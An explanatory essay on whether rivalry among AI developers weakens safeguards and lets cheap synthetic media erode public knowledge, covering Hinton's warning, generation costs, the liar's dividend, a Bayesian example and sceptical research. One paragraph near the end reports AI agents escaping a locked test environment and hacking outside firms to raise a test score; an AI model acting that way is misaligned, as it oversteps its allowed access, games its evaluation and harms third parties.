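# Competitive pressure between AI developers and the effect of synthetic images and text on public knowledge

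## Hinton's 2023 warning and the terms needed to test it

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots and image generators. Neural networks are mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data. In spring 2023, aged 75, he resigned from Google after about a decade there. On 1 May, The New York Times (2023) published an interview in which he described his fears about AI to the reporter Cade Metz. Some were about the long term (lost jobs, autonomous weapons and machines cleverer than people), and two were about the present.

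One of Hinton's immediate worries was a race between companies. Until the previous year, he said, Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology and had held back products that might cause harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot, built on technology from the startup OpenAI, to its search engine Bing. Google, whose core business was search, hurried to release something similar. Hinton said the competition might be impossible to stop. His other immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Fakes were already circulating, and Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, mentioned the pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that had spread a few weeks earlier.

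Only "proper steward" and the remark about knowing what is true are Hinton's own words here. The rest is Metz's paraphrase, and Metz put the two worries in neighbouring paragraphs but did not write that one causes the other. Other journalists supplied that connection. A retelling on the site TechYes, for example, describes the competition as "resulting in" a world of fakes. This is probably a fair reading of what Hinton thought. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists among his reasons for leaving his belief that the financial rewards of AI would overwhelm any incentive to limit its bad effects.

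The same day, Hinton wrote on Twitter that Metz had wrongly implied he left Google in order to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced the post in full. In the interview, then, Hinton was describing competitive pressure and predicting where it would lead, not accusing Google of having abandoned its precautions.

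He returned to the subject in December 2025, in Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI*. He said Google had large chatbots before anyone else but kept them back because it feared for its reputation after Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay in 2016 and withdrew it for posting racist messages. On this account, Google's restraint was partly commercial, since a bad release would have hurt the company and waiting did it little harm until a rival moved. In the discussion that follows, "competitive pressure" means the expected loss of users, revenue or standing to a rival that releases sooner or with fewer limits.

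### The warning as a chain

The argument that rivalry over search engines would leave the public unable to tell what is true has several steps, and each is a separate factual claim.

1. Rivalry leads frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, to weaken their safeguards. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of harm from a model.
2. Weaker safeguards mean more deceptive synthetic media, that is, images, video, audio or text that an AI model has made or substantially altered.
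3. People cannot recognise this material for what it is.
4. They meet it often.
5. It changes what they believe or whom they trust.

Any of these steps could hold while the next one fails. A company might drop a filter without causing more deception, because forgers already had another tool. Undetectable fakes might reach very few people. Someone might see a hundred fakes that all support opinions he already held. A long chain of steps is also less likely to hold than it seems. If someone judges each of five steps 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all five is about 33 per cent.

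Synthetic media could still mislead people even if no developer had ever neglected safeguards. Hinton would then be right about the effect on the public but wrong about its cause. The claims about rivalry and safeguards need evidence about how a few companies behaved, such as a memo showing a hurried release. Such a memo would not show that voters were fooled, so the claims about recognition, exposure and belief need separate evidence about the public. A survey showing distrust would not show why a company released a product when it did.

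Synthetic media is also not necessarily false or harmful. In December 2025 the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) described videos people were making with Sora 2, OpenAI's video app, ranging from a corgi climbing rocks to children carrying guns in school. The corgi video does not mislead anyone about anything important. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Plenty of deception needs no AI. A cheap fake, for example, is genuine material that someone has made misleading by cropping, slowing or splicing it, or by giving it a false caption. Misinformation is false or misleading content of any origin, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

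### How a generator turns a prompt into output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. Software splits a user's prompt into tokens and converts them to numbers. The layers of a neural network use these numbers to calculate each token's probability of coming next, for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" has a high probability and nearly every other token has a tiny one. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the longer text through the network to get the next, repeating this around 670 times for a 500-word article.

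The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the research, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward outputs people prefer and penalise other outputs.

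No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, so the same procedure produces both real and invented reports of a bank failure. Post-training can make accurate answers more likely for a user who wants accuracy, but it does much less to stop a user who wants a false report, unless the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests.

Many image generators use a different method, diffusion. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network, guided by the prompt, estimates what to remove. The software removes a little and repeats the step, often dozens of times, until a picture remains. Some newer systems instead build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. Video generators must also keep successive frames consistent. Even when the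 output of these systems looks like a photograph, it is not a record of an event, because no camera captured a real scene.

### What safeguards do

Developers can intervene at several points. Before training, they can remove dangerous or illegal material from the data. In post-training, they can teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for a photograph of a named candidate taking a bribe. Before release, staff or outside testers can try to provoke harmful output so that its cause can be fixed. Filters, which are separate programs, check prompts before they reach the model and text or pictures before they reach the user. Usage rules forbid such things as impersonation and give the company grounds to close an account. Monitoring after release can catch misuse that filters miss, such as an account that requests a thousand versions of one news story, each of which seems harmless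 on its own.

Marks on output instead inform people who encounter a fake, without removing it. A watermark is a statistical or visual signal in the output itself that lets someone identify it later. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it was edited.

None of these measures is fully reliable, so developers combine them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that a single failure does less damage.

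Safeguards can also put a developer at a disadvantage against rivals that omit them. Testing takes time, and monitoring needs staff. Refusals and filters turn away satirists and novelists as well as forgers, and those satirists and novelists may subscribe to another product instead. A watermark is cheap to add, but customers who want to pass off a picture as a photograph will prefer a product without one. If competitive pressure does weaken safeguards, it will probably first weaken those that delay a launch or annoy paying users.

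Most of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them elsewhere, without the developer's filters and monitoring. The downloaded model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but a user with some technical skill can train it to stop refusing. The sustainable-development institute IISD, summarising the 2026 safety report, singles out open-weight models as the case in which misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

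### What "cheap" means

Warnings about fakes often rest on how cheap they are to make, which can be checked against published prices. A thousand news articles of 500 words each come to about 667,000 tokens, at 75 words per 100 tokens. Google lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, so the thousand articles cost $2.50, or a quarter of a cent each. A thousand images from Google's image model Nano Banana 2.1 cost $33.60, at 3.36 cents each. The same calculation works for video and for the models in OpenAI's *Pricing*.

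| Order | Published price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 articles, GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's cheap model) | $1.20 per million output tokens | $0.80 |
| 1,000 articles, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $3.75 per million output tokens | $2.50 |
| 1,000 articles, GPT-6 Astra (an OpenAI flagship) | $50 per million output tokens | $33 |
| 1,000 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Nano Banana 2.1 | $0.0336 per image | $33.60 |
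| 1,000 ten-second video clips, Gemini Omni Flash | about $0.10 per second | about $1,000 |

The figures for text are rough. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 words, which puts the Gemini bill between $2.34 and $3.13. The prompts add a few cents. Many models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and both companies charge for it as output. If the reasoning were three times as long as the article, the bill would be $10. Google will double its price for this model in January 2027, but it halves the price for jobs that can wait and provides a limited amount of text for free. The total remains small with any of these adjustments.

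The thousand articles were not expensive in 2023 either. OpenAI still lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $60 per million output tokens, which comes to $40 for the thousand articles. In late 2026, a newer model can produce them for 80 cents. Competition probably accounts for part of the fall. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by roughly 80 per cent in July 2026, three weeks after launching it, and attributed the cut to more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) added that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. So competition can increase the supply of synthetic text without anyone removing a safeguard, a possibility the five-step chain leaves out.

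The prices do not include what it takes to find an audience. Anyone who wants to deceive people at scale also needs accounts to post from, a way to reach readers, and a story those readers will want to pass on. If those cost thousands of dollars, saving $39 on the writing changes very little. The saving on a convincing video could matter more, because making one might once have required actors and an editor.

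### Three harms

Hinton said that people would not be able to *know*, and a person can fail to know something without being fooled. The radio programme Science Friday recounted that after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, AI-made images of him in custody circulated online. Three people who scroll past one of these images might respond differently. The first takes it for a photograph and remembers false details from it. The second hears that it is fake and concludes that the capture never happened. The third cannot tell which parts of the story are true, decides that finding out is not worth the trouble, and stops following it.

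Believing false things, disbelieving true things and giving up on finding out what is true are different harms. People often group them under a phrase like "the death of truth", but one can decrease while another increases. In a programme about Sora, WBUR asked whether it was time to stop believing our eyes. Anyone who did so would fall for fewer fakes but would also reject genuine footage. This would help a politician caught on a real recording, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

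Researchers often measure discernment, the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. If people at first believe 80 per cent of true stories and 20 per cent of false ones, to use invented numbers, the gap is 60 points. It shrinks to 30 if they become more gullible and believe half of the false stories, but also if they become more suspicious and believe only half of the true ones. If suspicion lowers both figures by 20 points, the gap stays at 60, although people now reject a quarter of the true stories they used to accept. Experiments may also miss people who have given up and stopped looking at stories, because participants are shown the stories they judge.

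## The case that competition and cheap fakes endanger public knowledge

Some weeks before Hinton's interview, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had raised the race and the fakes together in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could reliably control, and asked whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The letter collected 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Quebec research institute Mila, was among the signatories, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

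The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that this pause would not have applied to products already on sale. Those products could already write propaganda. The letter's demands for systems to watermark and trace AI output, and for legal liability for the harm AI causes, are more relevant to the spread of synthetic images and text.

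The letter mentions the flood only in the first of four rhetorical questions and doesn't explain how a race would produce it. Lawyers, philosophers and a computer scientist have supplied most of the missing argument, much of it before the race began.

### Making a fake and checking one

Generating a ten-second video clip costs about a dollar at Google's late-2026 prices. To check such a clip, a journalist has to find out who filmed it, where and when, and whether anyone else saw the event. If that takes a hypothetical two hours at $40 an hour, checking the clip costs about 80 times as much as faking it, and the forger can make another the next day.

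Some fakes are easy to check against an original. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes a doctored picture of Emma González, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. It showed her ripping up the US Constitution, but in the real picture she was ripping up a shooting target. Journalists exposed the fake quickly because the real picture was already well known, the story had national attention and the forgery was poor. Many people believed it anyway. A clip generated entirely by a model has no original, so refuting it may require proof that the event never happened, such as evidence that the person was somewhere else.

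The volume of fakes makes this worse. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, points out that a forger can produce thousands of variants of a message and keep the ones that spread, while moderators and journalists have to deal with all of them. He calls the falling price of forgery a "cost collapse" but gives no figures for the cost of making or checking fakes. The gap between those two costs is probably large for a video of a supposed secret meeting and small for a fake quotation from a published speech.

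### Who pays for the checking

In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. Fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from public video and voice recordings. The employer lost the money, and other companies now have a reason to require a second approval for payments. Ferrara calls this kind of expense and delay an "epistemic tax".

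Economists would call the burden of detecting fakes an externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The developer of a video generator collects the subscription fee and the forger gets the video, while banks, courts, newsrooms and viewers have to work out what is real. A developer that adds filters or watermarks bears their full cost, including revenue from any users it loses to rivals, but most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Competition therefore gives each company a reason to do less to prevent fakes than all of them together would want.

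Ferrara argues only that institutions bear these burdens. Developers can suffer too, and Google held back its chatbots for years because it feared a bad release would damage its reputation. But a developer's reputation suffers only if people can trace the harm to its product. A watermark makes tracing easier, so a company that marks its output could get more of the blame than one that does not. Liability would change this only if victims could show whose model made the fake.

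The danger may not depend on competition between AI developers. In 2019, Chesney and Citron predicted that deepfake tools would spread despite any effort to contain them. Technologies that require a scarce material, such as plutonium, are easier to contain, but deepfakes require only knowledge, data and ordinary computers. If they were right, good fakes would have become cheap even without competition, though competition affects how soon.

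### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what anyone knows about public life comes from other people's word. The philosopher Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that it is reasonable to trust strangers partly because a recording might expose them if they lie. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop".

Recordings can make testimony more reliable in two ways. The first is by correcting it afterwards. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape from June 1972 emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. The second is by deterring false testimony. Someone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have captured it, so even a dishonest person has a reason to be accurate. Rini considers deterrence more important, but it is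 also harder to observe. She offers no measurements, only her suspicion that false testimony has declined since recording became common.

She then imagines a tape, released late in an election campaign, on which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian agents. Trump says it is a deepfake. Although Rini is no admirer of his, she writes that she would seriously doubt the tape, because so many people would have a motive to forge it. After a few such disputes, she expects people to treat recordings like paintings, which are only as reliable as whoever made them. A recording would then be just one more person's word, so it could no longer settle a dispute between two people, and liars would have less reason to fear being recorded.

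In late 2018, Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some of his opponents said the video was a deepfake. Rini thinks it was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

An obvious objection is that people have been faking photographs for a century, yet the public still believes much of what it hears. Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced comrades from pictures, and Photoshop later put similar tools on home computers. Rini's most interesting reply is that trust in photографs has depended on video as a check. When a strange photograph circulates, sceptics ask to see the video, but they have nothing comparable to ask for when they doubt the video itself. She also expects forgers to release many conflicting videos of the same event, until people give up assessing evidence and believe whatever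 suits them.

Rini admits that her claims about these crises are "speculative and somewhat vague", but she wrote that "within a few years" people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony. More than six years have passed, so if she was right, some sign of the change should be visible by now.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" a year before Rini's paper. It describes the advantage a guilty politician gains when he can dismiss real evidence as fake. He doesn't have to make a fake or know how to, because he only needs the public to have heard that software can imitate his face and voice.

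They wrote that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so a school course that only teaches pupils to distrust video could increase it. Only experiments can show how many voters accept such denials.

### How fakes weaken genuine videos

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry, which can make it reasonable to doubt a genuine video. On his account, a video carries the information that an event happened if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. The bigger the difference in likelihood, the more information the video carries.

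In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) retells Fallis's comparison of fake videos to snakes. Some harmless king snakes are coloured very much like venomous coral snakes. The more of these king snakes there are in a forest, the less reliably the colouring indicates venom, even though the coral snakes are as venomous as ever. Fake videos likewise make genuine ones less informative without altering them. In the extreme case, Fallis said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), videos and photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing".

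Harris adds that only relevant fakes have this effect. A huge number of pornographic deepfakes does little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech. This matters for early statistics because 96 per cent of the roughly 15,000 deepfakes that the security firm Deeptrace found online in 2019 were pornography.

Hinton worried about what people can know, and Matthews (2023) goes further than Fallis on this question in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. He uses an old philosophical puzzle in which a driver passes through a county full of barn fronts with nothing behind them. By chance, the driver looks at the only real barn and thinks it is a barn. He is right, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could so easily have been wrong. Someone who happens to watch a genuine video among many fakes may be in the same position. Matthews shows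 that one prominent theory of knowledge implies this about online videos, and he looks at two others that might avoid that conclusion.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the loss could be. Suppose someone accuses a minister of taking a bribe, and a viewer gives the accusation a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the bribe happened, there is a probability of 0.5 that a clip of it appears. If it did not happen, there is a probability of 0.001 that a convincing fake appears. The viewer then sees a clip. The rule is:

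P(bribe | clip) = P(clip | bribe) × P(bribe) ÷ [P(clip | bribe) × P(bribe) + P(clip | no bribe) × P(no bribe)]

The vertical bar means "given". The top line of the fraction is the probability that the bribe happened and a clip appeared, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The bottom line adds to this the probability that there was no bribe and someone faked a clip, 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Dividing 0.05 by 0.0509 gives about 0.98, so the clip raises the viewer's estimate from 10 to 98 per cent.

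Now suppose fakes are so cheap to make that a convincing one appears for one false accusation in ten. The second term becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the same clip raises the estimate only to 0.05 / 0.14, or about 36 per cent. Counting 10,000 such accusations, of which 1,000 are true, may make the reason easier to see.

| | Fake for 1 in 1,000 false accusations | Fake for 1 in 10 false accusations |
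|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips | 500 | 500 |
| Fake clips | 9 | 900 |
| Share of clips that are genuine | 98% | 36% |

Both columns include 500 genuine clips, but in the second, the 500 guilty ministers in those clips are hard to distinguish from 900 innocent ones. This is an example of the liar's dividend. The viewer cannot tell who took a bribe, even though she has not made a mistake or believed a fake.

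The second column assumes a great many fakes. If a convincing one appeared for one false accusation in 100, ten times the original rate, the clip would still raise the viewer's confidence to 85 per cent. The rate would have to reach about one in 18 for the clip to leave her at 50 per cent.

The example also leaves out the clip's source, which viewers usually know something about. If a newspaper's checks let through a fake for only one in 1,000 false accusations, and it still publishes genuine clips at the original rate, an accusation supported by one of its clips is 98 per cent likely to be true, however many fakes circulate elsewhere.

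Corroboration can help too. In the world of common fakes, each clip is five times as likely to appear if the bribe happened as if it did not. A second, independent clip would raise the estimated probability of the bribe from 36 to 74 per cent, and a third to 93. These figures hold only if the clips are independent. In 2016, Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter. The campaign replied that no camera had captured it, and reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini uses the case to show how fakes could weaken corroboration. The videos were persuasive because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight, but a forger who can produce one angle cheaply may be able to produce three.

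The example also assumes that the viewer knows how common fakes are, but real viewers do not. If the true rate is one in 1,000 but she believes from news coverage that it is one in ten, her confidence will reach only 36 per cent when the evidence justifies 98. Exaggerated warnings could therefore make people doubt genuine evidence, which is some of the harm that people fear from fakes.

### When a society discounts everything

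Ferrara extends the argument from single clips to institutions. Courts, banks and newspapers rely on documents, faces and voices because these used to be expensive to forge. He argues that as forgery gets cheaper and harder to spot, societies may "rationally" move towards discounting digital evidence altogether. The paradox in his title is that any evidence is worth less as the technology gets better at producing it. People who can afford lawyers and forensic experts could still prove what happened to them, but others might not.

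"Altogether" is a strong word for the example, in which even the devalued clip more than triples the viewer's estimate. A clip would stop being evidence only if clips were as likely to appear for false accusations as for true ones, which would require a fake for half of all false accusations. Ferrara's conclusion could also hold because checking takes time. A busy person who would need hours to tell real clips from fake ones may sensibly ignore them all. This seems more plausible for news about distant strangers than for a video of one's own street.

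Ferrara also lists four measurable changes to expect if he is right. People would rely more on authenticated channels, corrections would take longer and reach fewer of those who saw the fake, institutions would spend more on verification, and more public figures would dismiss evidence as fake.

### Which premises need evidence

Parts of the case are conceptual. If convincing fakes of a certain kind become more likely while everything else stays the same, a clip of that kind is weaker evidence for what it appears to show. This follows from Bayes' rule, so no survey could refute it. Viewers who know about the fakes and reason correctly will also find it more plausible when someone falsely denies that a real clip is genuine. A company that only maximises profit will ignore harm to outsiders unless law, reputation or its customers make that harm reduce its profits. It is a philosophical question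 whether someone who forms a true belief by happening to pick a genuine video has knowledge.

Claims about the size and frequency of the harm need evidence. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may make false positives more likely but still think the threat might be negligible. Fallis's argument does not rule that out, because it does not establish how often convincing fakes accompany false claims, or how many of those fakes viewers and editors catch. Rini's argument needs evidence that fear of recordings keeps people honest and that this fear is fading. Hinton's warning and the argument about externalities both need evidence of what developers did when they faced rivals.

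## The case for early release and the case that fears of fakes are overstated

AI developers and misinformation researchers have disputed different parts of warnings like Hinton's. Developers accept that they compete and argue that releasing systems early makes those systems safer. Misinformation researchers say little about how companies behave, but argue that cheaply made fakes will change what people believe much less than feared.

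### What a company learns by releasing early

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and in steps so that developers and society can learn from real use. It was more cautious in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, a language model far weaker than ChatGPT, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI explained the change in an early 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at any mental task, to arrive in a sudden jump, and thought it could prepare only by practicing on weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. It wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" on this view, because it can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one.

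The argument for early release is strongest for rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. Testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing that answer at all. If the public makes 100 million requests a day, the answer will appear about 100 times on the first day, and the company's monitoring may catch it. The public also includes fraudsters and bored teenagers, who will try things that no tester thought of.

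OpenAI also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Many people probably learned from the fake pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, with almost no harm done, that software can invent a photograph of a famous person. If every company had kept its image generator secret until the pictures were flawless, the public would have had to learn this from a much more convincing fake, perhaps on a more serious subject.

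But people may simply learn to be suspicious. *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) describes an experiment in which Tulin and colleagues showed Canadian adults a short video about how AI tools can create political disinformation. Afterwards, the participants found both disinformation and real news less credible. A public can adapt to fakes in this way without becoming better informed.

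Competition may discipline developers, because customers can leave a company whose product embarrasses or misleads them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 without any law requiring it to. But customers mostly punish faults that hurt them, and someone who pays for a convincing fake of a rival candidate and gets one has no reason to leave.

Finally, developers argue that a careful company that holds back only leaves the market to careless ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers said that no single lab could slow down alone, and American companies and officials also feared that slowing down would hand the lead to China. By this reasoning, if one image generator refuses to depict politicians and an equally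 good one does not, forgers will use the second, and the first company will lose customers without preventing many fakes.

But every company can reason this way, including the careless ones. If they all do, none holds back, even if all would prefer that everyone did. The petitioners therefore asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow development for everyone, rather than concluding that their employers should continue their releases.

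### Who bears the cost of the lessons

In the example of the rare fault, the company learned about it because 100 people received dangerous answers. Those people had at least chosen to use the product. Critics mainly object to iterative deployment because, while developers are learning, it also harms people who never made that choice.

This is a problem for learning from early release as well as for fairness. OpenAI can see what its users type and whether they complain, but it usually cannot see what happens after someone posts a downloaded picture in a private group. The people in that group can't report a fake they haven't noticed. So a company probably learns a lot about bad medical advice from early release, but much less about successful deception. It can also correct a chatbot on its own computers overnight, but it cannot recall copied fakes or downloaded open-weight models.

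Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement for another reason. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its own history and said the statement nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence would be hard to get for fakes, because the feared loss of trust would be slow and could have many other causes.

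OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those models to trusted users, or release only tools that the models helped develop. The misuses it wants to prevent include scams and "personalized propaganda".

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. This happened during testing, so it does not show that releasing products early is a mistake, and it had nothing to do with fakes. But OpenAI learned from an incident that harmed outsiders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to "harden". Altman was now using society's need for time as a reason to slow down, though OpenAI had earlier used it as a reason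 to release early and in steps.

### Why more fakes may not mean more people fooled

The misinformation researchers start from the point that a fake has no effect until somebody sees it. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) quoted the line from Metz's interview about people not being able to know what is true as one of several fears they considered overblown.

To the worry that synthetic text and images will increase the quantity of falsehood online, Simon and his co-authors reply that the internet already holds far more than anyone wants to read. The average user consumes very little of it, and a small, very active minority consumes most. These people seek it out because they are more partisan or trust institutions less than others do, not because they have special access to it. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online in every country but are more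 popular in more corrupt ones. If demand and attention limit how much falsehood people read, new false articles will mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.

This argument is persuasive for websites that people choose to visit, but less so for video feeds, where an algorithm picks the next clip and may show viewers fakes they didn't look for.

The second worry is that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. The three researchers point out that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother with it, because a crude picture that supports the right story is good enough. A polished video may even look less authentic than a shaky one. Who shares a video also matters more than how good it looks. In *Don't panic yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) compare a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC with a beautiful one from an unknown account. The BBC's video will have more influence,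 because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Simon and Altay add that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. This argument is weaker when a forger uses AI to imitate a trusted source, for example by cloning a newsreader's voice or copying a broadcaster's logo.

AI could improve accurate reporting as well as misinformation, and accurate reporting is much more common. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that misinformation would gain overall only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. Suppose 98 of every 100 stories someone reads are accurate, and AI makes her one percentage point more likely to believe each accurate story. On average, she gains 0.98 of a true belief. To add as many false beliefs, AI would have to make her 49 points more likely to believe each of the two false stories.

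The arithmetic is right, but it gives all beliefs equal weight. One false belief about where to vote could do more harm than 49 true beliefs about football do good.

Lastly, people worry that AI will tailor lies to each reader. The sceptics point to decades of research into political advertising, which has mostly found tiny effects. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters received an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and the adverts hardly changed what they did. A campaign that tailors its message to each voter also needs good data about those voters and must pay a platform to reach them, and AI doesn't make either much cheaper.

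The 2023 article also acknowledges limited evidence that politicians can benefit from the liar's dividend, but doubts that this depends on AI. Donald Trump was already questioning the "Access Hollywood" tape, a 2005 recording of him, in 2017. The article suggests that such denials succeed when the audience already trusts or supports the person making them. Rini's argument was about people with no such loyalty, so the example of Trump's supporters does little to test it.

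Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with many competing news outlets, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere. They also warn that the alarm itself does harm, such as reducing trust in accurate news. An experiment by Dobber and colleagues, which Farooq and de Vreese also describe, supports this. Dutch participants who read negative articles about AI disinformation came to trust journalism less.

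### The cost of reaching people

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation catastrophe, because it makes lies cheaper to produce but not to distribute. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they tested this prediction on a database of AI use in that year's elections. Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For each of the others, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars.

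A robocall in January 2024 used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The message was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it. In India, somebody edited a video in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said his opponent would not win. They cut out the word "not", which required no AI.

These examples show that AI added little to the fakes people made in 2024. They are weaker evidence about fakes that nobody could afford to make before. A different picture for each of a thousand local elections would cost $300,000 in total at $300 each, but about $34 at Google's late-2026 prices. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that someone still has to get each picture in front of voters in each place. That is true, but posting it in a local Facebook group may be enough.

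They also argue that successful misinformation operations target people who already agree with the message and so don't examine it closely, and that opponents are hard to convince however good the fake is. They think this applies best to polarised countries with close elections, where partisans can already find all the misinformation they want.

Kapoor and Narayanan recall that OpenAI held back GPT-2 largely over fears of misinformation, and that similar fears greeted LLaMA, a much more powerful model that Meta released openly in 2023. By December 2024 they had seen no evidence that anyone had used such models to persuade voters on a large scale. Their conclusion covers only political misinformation. They call sexual deepfakes and the liar's dividend real dangers, and treat financial scams as a separate problem, where a better fake might well be more convincing.

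### What the sceptics have since conceded

In 2025, Simon and Altay still thought the fears were overblown, but they had softened their position. In 2023, with Mercier, they had said they knew of no argument that AI would help misinformation far more than reliable news. They now assumed that cheaper high-quality content would benefit misinformation proportionally more. Newsrooms have reputations to protect and already have money for good production, while people who spread falsehoods have neither. Simon and Altay did not say that the difference would approach the 20-fold threshold.

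Simon and Altay also conceded that language models were clearly persuasive. The 2023 article had called it "so far unproven" that AI would produce more persuasive personalised content, but by 2025 experiments had shown that conversations with a chatbot could change people's minds about conspiracy theories and vaccines. They were reassured by early evidence that the chatbots persuaded people by giving them facts. One chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a real one, the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. If persuasion depends on good evidence, chatbots are more useful to people who argue honestly than to people who lie.

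Two large studies from December 2025, both described in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, are less reassuring. In one, American voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported Trump or Harris, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In the other, with nearly 77,000 British participants, chatbots were most persuasive when researchers told them to provide lots of facts, but this instruction also made them less accurate.

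Altay, who took no part in either study, said the effects were "much bigger" than those of traditional campaigns and closer to those of experts talking to people one on one. This is a change from the sceptics' earlier emphasis on small effects, but it doesn't overturn their argument about distribution. The researchers had recruited people to talk to the bots, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to start a conversation. Participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted.

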